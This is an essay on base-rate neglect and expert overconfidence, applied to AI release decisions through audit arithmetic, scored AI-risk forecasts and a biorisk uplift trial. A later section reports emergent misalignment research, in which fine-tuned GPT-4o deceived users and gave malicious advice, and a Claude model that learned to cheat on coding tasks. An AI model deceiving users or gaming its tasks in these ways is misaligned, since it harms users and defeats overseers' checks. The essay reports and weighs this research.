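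Experience doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. Officers who selected candidates for the Israeli army's officer school also predicted each successful candidate's final grade. They knew from research that such predictions correlated only weakly with later performance, at about 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who looks two standard deviations above average should get a prediction only 0.6 standard deviations above average. But the officers predicted as if their evidence were strong. In over 200 cases, their predictions were about as spread out as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

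### How far people neglect base rates

In the best-known problem in this literature, a cab hits someone at night and drives off in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones "Green" and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones "Green", so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) pooled three studies with 147 participants and found that both the median and the most common answer were 80%.

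Bar-Hillel thought that people ignore base rates because the figures seem irrelevant to them. She tested this by keeping the numbers and changing the story. In one version, one of a pumping station's two motors has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to the other motor. The base rate should seem relevant here because it describes a weakness in a particular machine, and 39 people gave a median probability of 40% that the other motor was at fault, close to the correct 41%. The effect was less reliable across seven problems designed to make the two kinds of information seem equally relevant. The medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer overall was still 80%, which ignores the base rate.

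The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), argues that people find information more relevant when it is more specific to the case or seems to cause the outcome. If that carries over to AI, a safety team might dismiss "one in ten releases leads to an incident" but pay attention to "one in ten models trained this way learns to hide its mistakes", even if the two figures deserve equal weight.

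Some critics think psychologists have exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, concluded that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the task. They use base rates more when the rates are reliable, learned from experience, or presented as counts. The engineer-lawyer result is consistent with this, since the five-point difference was statistically significant, though it was about a seventh of the difference that Bayes' rule required in the example of Jack. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a reply to Koehler, found his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended Bayes' rule as a standard.

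Other objections concern the engineer-lawyer problem itself. The 30% applies to Jack only if somebody picked his description at random from the 100. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had participants draw the descriptions themselves, and the participants' answers moved closer to Bayes' rule. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, point out that the problem has no Bayesian solution, because nobody has measured how much better the stereotype fits engineers than lawyers. Without that number, no single answer can be checked against Bayes' rule, but Kahneman and Tversky compared the answers of two groups, which doesn't require it.

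### Why counting cases helps

The most useful criticism was that researchers had asked the question in an unhelpful form. Suppose that 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, and that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then 7.8%, but in an older study by Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

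The same problem is easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, call this a frequency format. Later papers call the figures natural frequencies, meaning counts from following one group of people through the test. The 8 and the 95 already reflect the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

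Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. The students' answers followed Bayes' rule 16% of the time when the problems used the usual percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. In their written working, the students more often multiplied the base rate by the detection rate and forgot the false alarms than ignored the base rate.

Physicians also do better with natural frequencies: Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of them reached the Bayesian answer in that format. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that the format helps, though many people still get the answer wrong. In the original experiment, about half the answers were wrong even with frequencies, so bad wording can't explain all the errors.

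### An audit of 1,000 models

The same arithmetic applies to a safety audit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate models have a serious hidden defect, and the audit flags 90% of the defective models and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are defective, and an audit is right 90% of the time for both defective and sound models. It flags 116 models, of which 18 are defective (about 16%), and clears 884, of which 2 are defective (about 0.2%). Someone who ignores the base rate will consider only the audit's 90% accuracy, and so will put the probability of a defect at 90% for a flagged model and 10% for a cleared one.

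Both of those estimates are too high, so in this example base-rate neglect makes a developer too cautious. Under the 1% limit from the earlier safety-margin example, a developer who believes that a cleared model has a 10% chance of a defect will never release anything.

Neglecting the base rate becomes dangerous when the rate rises. If the next generation of models is more capable and 200 in 1,000 have a serious defect, the same audit flags 180 defective models and 80 sound ones, and clears 20 defective models and 720 sound ones. The risk in a cleared model is now 20 in 740, or 2.7%, which is twelve times what it was. Because the audit's accuracy has not changed, a team that had learned to trust a clean result could not tell from the accuracy figures that it should now hold cleared models back.

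A second audit would help if it didn't share the first one's weaknesses. If the two audits made their mistakes independently, a model from the original 1,000 that both flagged would have a 62% chance of being defective.

### Why nobody agrees on the base rate

Developers can estimate an audit's detection rate by planting defects in test models and counting how many the audit finds. The base rate, the "20 in 1,000", is harder to estimate because it requires a reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use for a new model.

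Suppose 3 of the industry's last 100 major releases led to a serious incident, and one of those incidents came from the last four releases by the company being assessed. The base rate is 3% if experts use the industry's record and 25% if they use the company's. The industry's record is larger, but most of it concerns other companies' models, some of which were not capable of causing much harm. The company's own record is more relevant, but it has only four cases, so one incident more or less would change the estimate by 25 percentage points.

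Bar-Hillel raised this difficulty for the taxi. If you knew the proportion of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, you would use it in place of the figure for the whole city. But if the local figure is itself only an estimate, you can't throw the city's figure away. One common compromise is to treat the wider record as if it were worth *m* extra cases:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{1 + 0.03\,m}{4 + m}$$

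With *m* = 4 the estimate is 14%, and with *m* = 20 it is about 7%. The right value of *m* depends on how similar the company's releases are to everyone else's, which is usually what people disagree about. A developer may say that its new model is a modest update to the last one, which did no harm. A critic may reply that the new model can break into computer networks on its own, so the record of models that couldn't is little use. The developer and the critic can agree on every past incident and on Bayes' rule and still give very different probabilities.

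Koehler noted that real-world base rates are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, whereas researchers running laboratory experiments give participants a single base rate and treat it as correct. An AI evaluator who gives little weight to a base rate may therefore have good reason to doubt it. Even so, it would be better to report estimates from two or three reference classes than to omit the base rate, because readers could then see how much the evaluator's conclusion depends on the choice of reference class.

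### Too sure of the answer

In a typical study of overconfidence, people answer a general-knowledge question and then state the probability that they are right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* gives the example of asking whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people typically get about 60% of answers right when they say 70%, and about 75% right when they say 90%. When they say they are certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time. Participants were willing to bet money on the answers they called certain, so their confidence was apparently sincere.

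Warnings don't remove the problem. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, ran eight experiments on a range of judgement tasks, and participants were almost uniformly overconfident even after the researchers had told them the tasks were difficult. (Asking people for reasons why they might be wrong has worked somewhat better.)

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early research and found that most people were overconfident, with weather forecasters as the main exception. People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, someone might average 75% confidence on a hard set of questions and get 60% right, then average 85% on an easy set and get 92% right.

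Experts may be overconfident partly because they trust consistent evidence too much. Kahneman and Tversky found that people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. But grades often agree because they measure much the same thing, and then the second grade adds little information. Experts may likewise be more confident in their predictions about a model that passes five similar safety tests than about one with mixed results on five different tests, even though the mixed results could contain more information.

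*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when an audit team believes it found 19 of 20 planted defects but found only 14. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others, such as a rival company's team. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is accurate, as when an expert says a model will misbehave between 5 and 10 times in 100,000 conversations and it does so 40 times.

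People can overestimate their own performance, overrate themselves relative to others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate, which is called overprecision. These three kinds of overconfidence don't always occur together. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three. It also matters most for release decisions because it produces probabilities that are too close to zero and ranges that are too narrow.

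### Political experts and weather forecasters

The largest study of expert forecasts is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living. Many of the questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers equal chances, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders.

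How well experts did depended mainly on how they thought. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own speciality, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better. When forecasts failed, experts often said that the event had nearly happened or would still happen later. Such excuses are sometimes correct, but an expert who always accepts them will never find out that she is overconfident.

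Weather forecasters learn by the next evening whether it rained. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, groups them with expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as people who show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all three get regular feedback. Feedback is probably an important reason for their calibration, but it may also help that they answer the same kind of question repeatedly and have good base rates to start from. Nobody randomly assigned people to become weather forecasters or political analysts, so comparing the two groups can't separate these possible causes.

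### How much of the overconfidence is real?

Several psychologists have argued that much of the measured overconfidence comes from the experiments, partly from how researchers choose questions. Suppose people judge which of two cities is larger by which has the better-known football team, and this works for 80% of all pairs. Being 80% confident is then reasonable. If a researcher picks interesting pairs, in which the smaller city often has the better-known team, the same people may get only 60% right and look overconfident. Gigerenzer (1991) and Juslin (1994) made similar arguments. When researchers chose questions at random, most of the overconfidence on questions with two possible answers disappeared.

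Gigerenzer also objected to treating confidence in a single answer as a probability. When he and his colleagues asked people how many questions in a whole set they had answered correctly, the estimates were about right or slightly too low.

The other problem is random error, which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu analysed in 1994. Take an evaluator who makes 300 forecasts, of which 100 concern events with a 40% chance, 100 concern events with a 60% chance and 100 concern events with an 80% chance. Her judgement is right on average, but it wobbles. Half the time she states the true chance, a quarter of the time she says 20 points too much, and a quarter of the time 20 points too little. Her record looks like this:

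| She says | Number of forecasts | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 40% |
| 40% | 75 | 47% |
| 60% | 100 | 60% |
| 80% | 75 | 73% |
| 100% | 25 | 80% |

Random error in a forecaster's judgments can make her look overconfident even if she has no tendency to exaggerate. For example, her forecasts might average 60%, and 60% of the events might happen, yet the things she calls certain might fail to happen 20% of the time, the rate Koriat and colleagues reported. Her extreme forecasts are too confident because a forecast is more likely to be extreme when error has pushed it there. Erev and colleagues showed that the same data could suggest overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether researchers grouped the answers by stated probability or by how often the events happened.

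This objection matters for psychology, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the forecasts. If an evaluator says she is certain that a model is safe, and she is wrong 20% of the time when she is certain, releasing the model is risky whether her errors come from bias or noise. The cause does affect how the errors can be corrected. Averaging several evaluators' forecasts would cancel much of the noise if their errors were independent, but it would not remove a bias they share.

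Some overconfidence also remains when researchers use better methods. Klayman, Soll, González-Vallejo and Barlas designed experiments in 1999 to remove these statistical effects. They found little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but a lot when people gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true figure. Ranges are also the natural format for forecasts of how often a model will misbehave or when it will cross a risk threshold.

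The choice of questions in studies may not explain away safety experts' errors. Researchers who pick tricky questions make participants look worse at judging probabilities than they are in daily life, but tricky cases are part of the job in AI safety. Evaluators spend much of their time on models whose good behaviour in tests might be misleading.

### Where release decisions fit

None of these experiments involved releasing an AI model, so applying their results to release decisions is an inference. Still, people who judge releases seem to work in conditions more like those of Tetlock's analysts than those of weather forecasters.

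Experts have few cases to learn from. Anthropic published at least four system cards between June and September 2026, while someone who forecasts rain can make a prediction every day. Feedback also arrives late, if at all. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that one of its safeguards was off, and a developer that cancels a release never learns whether the model would have caused harm.

AI systems change from one release to the next, which makes past feedback less useful and the reference class hard to agree on. An evaluator who has learned how often a warning sign matters in one model can't assume that it matters as often in its successor. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can rely on rain clouds behaving much as they did ten years ago.

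A stake in the outcome can make predictions better or worse calibrated. A bookmaker loses money when his odds are wrong, which gives him a reason to be well calibrated. An AI developer gains from releasing a model on time, and other people may bear much of the harm if its safety estimate is too optimistic, so it may have less reason to be well calibrated. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, though some depend on the developer for access.

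All this makes miscalibration likely, but experts could be either overconfident or underconfident. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, and if serious incidents are rare, whether a release will pass without one is an easy question. An evaluator might say 90% when the true figure is 99%. Overconfidence is more of a concern on questions that experts often get wrong, such as whether a model will find a new way round its safeguards or how much a rate of misbehaviour will change.

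Experts can also learn calibration more easily from some safety outcomes than from others. Test results often come back within hours or days, and a single release can involve dozens of tests. If staff wrote down a predicted range for every score before running the tests, they would get feedback almost as quickly as a weather forecaster does, though only on how the model behaves in tests.

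## How accurate have people been when they forecast AI risk levels and the results of safety studies?

Only a few groups made numerical forecasts about AI safety early enough that the outcomes are now known. Their records are short, and many of the questions are about a model's score on a test rather than harm. These records still allow a first look at whether AI safety forecasters show the overconfidence that psychologists found in students and political analysts.

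### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments to the public, asked people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes them as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents already expected a lot from AI, so their answers are weak evidence of how a broader group of experts would have done.

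Four of the questions concerned OpenAI's risk scorecard. At the time, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before taking safeguards into account. Respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a higher level than it had for its o1-preview model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
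|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The median forecaster's Brier score for the three questions with an outcome is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3, or about 0.258. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The median forecaster's log score is also slightly worse, at 0.715 against 0.693.

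I would not make much of this, and neither should the forecasters' critics.

If the median for CBRN had been 32% instead of 30%, the crowd would have scored better than a constant forecast of 50%. If the three events were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would see all three happen about 12% of the time. That chance is higher if one stronger model tends to raise several levels at once, which seems likely. Because all three events happened, these questions can't measure discrimination, which requires comparing forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that didn't.

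### One ruling decides the score

In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, OpenAI replaced the framework behind the questions. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Cybersecurity and autonomy caused no trouble, because OpenAI had already reported medium levels under the old rules, for its research tool Deep Research and its model o3-mini respectively. Persuasion was gone. OpenAI planned to handle that danger through other policies, so nobody will ever score the 40%. (As a "no" it would have brought the average down to 0.233, and as a "yes" it would have pushed it up to 0.283.)

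The CBRN question was harder to resolve. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that it would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the danger, but Epoch AI's table of final results lists it as a "yes". Either ruling is defensible. OpenAI's new category covers the biological and chemical dangers that most respondents probably had in mind, but their forecasts were about the old one.

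Without the CBRN question, the median forecaster's Brier score is 0.141, comfortably better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The ruling on that one question determines whether the crowd looks fairly good or slightly worse than that baseline. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland was in charge of these decisions, so he kept his own place on the leaderboard anonymous.

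The forecasting site Metaculus also hosted this CBRN question. The community forecast was 40%, based on nine people, soon after the question opened (Metaculus, 2024), and later fell to 10% (Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*). If the right answer is "yes", the forecast became less accurate as forecasters learned more. Some of them may have doubted that the new category would count.

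Even a clear "yes" would only have shown what OpenAI reported. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents misjudged the company's behaviour because they expected it to avoid reporting high risks.

### The same crowd on test scores

Respondents also forecast seven quantities, and many added an 80% range to their estimates. Five were the best scores any AI system would reach on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

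| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
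| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, which is remarkably close to 80% given how narrow people's ranges usually are in laboratory studies. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, so a single surprise, such as the revenue figure, affects more than a hundred of them. They are therefore weaker evidence of calibration than 906 independent tests would be. Well under half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the figure for that row may refer to the older result.

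The near-perfect median for FrontierMath is also partly luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. These errors happened to cancel when the organisers combined the groups.

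Cybench matters most for safety because a model that wins hacking competitions might also help real attackers. The median forecast for it was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought the problems were hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied. Others expected developers to keep quiet about high scores. The organisers had also given everyone a starting point that was ten points too low. They listed the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

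Good forecasters made errors in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark and "fine" on OpenAI's risk levels. She had predicted $17 billion of revenue, but the organisers counted about $30.5 billion.

### Forecasts from 2022

A year is a short horizon, and the AI Digest respondents had just seen o3. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in 2022, before ChatGPT had made language models famous. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually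 happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast, and the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts imply about 1 in 500.

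But the four results were clearly not independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise all of them. In the extreme case, where any advance big enough for an Olympiad gold also delivers the other three results, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Giving a 2.3% chance to something that then happens is still a bad miss, but people who make many forecasts should occasionally have one.

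Experts led on the AI questions, but across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the medians beat trend extrapolation.

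These forecasters underestimated AI progress, but they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, and experts gave 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was.

### A biology test passed years early

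The tournament's AI questions were about general ability. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about AI abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One question was when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

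Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI models to match a top team only after 2030, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio established this result together. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of its thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats.

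A five-year error is large, but people's confidence can't be inferred from the published median dates. A participant whose median was 2031 would have been badly overconfident if they gave 2025 a 1% chance, but not if they gave it a 15% chance.

The experts also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. Nobody can score either forecast yet. The fivefold increase depends on the assumption that a model that answers virologists' questions can make a dangerous person more capable in the lab. Researchers tested part of that assumption later in 2025.

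### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

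The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 participants in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Researchers had collected forecasts before anybody knew this. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while the trial was still running. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that the trial's team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

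| Source of the forecast | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group's forecasts were too high in both columns. The superforecasters did better than the biosecurity experts, and the virologists, who know the most about the work, did worst. This ranking is weak evidence because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

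Chance might explain the miss for the internet group, since five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time if the true success rate were 12%. But it can't explain the miss for the other group. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in only about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen in fewer than one in 200.

Still, much of the error concerns novices and not language models. The overall medians imply that the models would multiply success by 27/12, or 2.25. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on the core sequence by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. A doubling is therefore unlikely but not excluded. Oddly, the virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate. They may have understood the value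 of the models quite well and forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.)

Because so few people finished, the trial also had less statistical power than its designers had intended, with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people who had the models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The planners had expected beginners to need a teacher to learn cell culture, so its results surprised them in the opposite direction from those of the other tasks.

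### A test score is a poor stand-in for harm

In biology, experts expected a model to match virologists on a test years later than one did, and they overestimated how much models would help beginners. A single attitude, such as scepticism about AI, would not produce both errors.

Hong and colleagues suggest why the two differed. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people can learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

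On the CBRN question in the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much language models could help non-experts, citing GPT-5.2, which apparently met OpenAI's definition of high risk. But people who forecast the results of the one large trial that measured actual help overestimated it. Both findings could be right, because GPT-5.2 came out after the trial and may be a much better laboratory assistant than the models its participants used. However, a company's decision about a risk level doesn't measure what beginners can do, so forecasters can underestimate the risk levels companies will assign and still overestimate how much models help beginners.

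The trial is also only a proxy for the real-world risk, since its participants had a stocked laboratory, worked on separate tasks and never had to obtain dangerous material. When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their answer. That seems reasonable, because the failure of a few beginners using last year's models is weak evidence about what a determined group could do with next year's.

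### An experiment that surprised researchers

Emergent misalignment, a much-cited finding, also surprised alignment researchers. A model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Owain Evans and his colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them to the user. The model then deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis.

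Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues described one of their experiments to people and asked them to predict the result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and recalls that people did not expect what happened. He doesn't say how many people took part or what probabilities they gave, so their forecasts can't be scored. Someone who gave the result a 30% chance and someone who gave it a 1% chance would both count as not expecting it, but their Brier scores would be 0.49 and 0.98.

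These surveys also have a selection problem, because researchers have a reason to run one when a result is surprising. If a hundred other experiments had come out as everyone expected, nobody would have surveyed people about them, and the published record would contain only the failed prediction. A fairer test would mix the real finding with plausible results that did not occur and ask for a probability on each.

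The outcome has since become less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found the effect consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it very sensitive to small features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models' behavior almost at once, but the researchers then found that much of the improvement came from the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates depend on which judge grades the answers and where researchers set the cut-off, and that a model may look misaligned when extra training has only made it less competent.

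So an expert who had predicted "this training will not make a model broadly misaligned" would have been wrong about GPT-4o and right about most of those 12 models. Other results suggest the effect is real. Evans points out that Anthropic found it in a more realistic setting, where a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that other training data produced it in weaker models. A forecast could be scored only if it specified the model, the training data, the judge and the rate that counts as misaligned.

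### Overconfidence, a lean, or a few surprises?

The AI Digest ranges are the best direct evidence on overconfidence, and they show little of it. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability for an Olympiad gold looks overconfident, but one forecast can't establish a pattern. The published medians for the virology test and the laboratory trial show which way people erred, but not how confident they were.

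The direction of forecasters' errors depended on the subject. They tended to underestimate benchmark scores, badly in 2022 and less so at the end of 2024. They also underestimated revenue, but they overestimated what beginners would achieve in a laboratory and how much the American public would worry about technology. Because revenue also depends on people, the pattern isn't simply one of underestimating AI and overestimating its effects on people. Part of the apparent improvement since 2022 may come from who answered, since AI Digest's readers were unusually bullish and the tournament's superforecasters were not.

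Most of the underestimates have a plausible common cause, which is that language models improved faster than people had expected. That makes the record thinner than it looks. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information about an average error as this many independent outcomes:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The surveys, the tournament and the trial supply 17 AI outcomes: three risk levels, seven quantities, four tournament results, the virology test and the two arms of the trial. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.2, they provide about as much information as four independent outcomes, and if it is 0.5, about as much as two. The true correlation is unknown, but with so few independent outcomes, a run of low forecasts could reflect a lasting bias or one big surprise counted many times. The laboratory trial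 is especially useful because a better model did not automatically produce a higher result. More outcomes of that kind would better distinguish the two explanations than another dozen benchmarks would.

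## How well do tests before release predict what a model does after release?

Surveyed experts have to imagine how a new model will behave, but its developer can run it. Most tests before release use prompts written or chosen because they are hard, hostile or known to have made earlier models fail. A bad result shows that a model can misbehave but gives little idea of how often it will, because ordinary users rarely send similar prompts.

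OpenAI's advance forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking were an attempt to predict those frequencies, and in June 2026 its researchers published the method together with a record of how well it had worked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with a new model. (This Williams is not the one who led the biorisk survey.)

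### Replaying old conversations

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour under fixed instructions, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
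5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team used GPT-5 as the starting point and reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 afterwards.

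The team left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of training on their data. The "real rate" is therefore the rate in one large part of chat use.

To compare a forecast with the real rate, the team mainly used what it calls the symmetric multiplicative error:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

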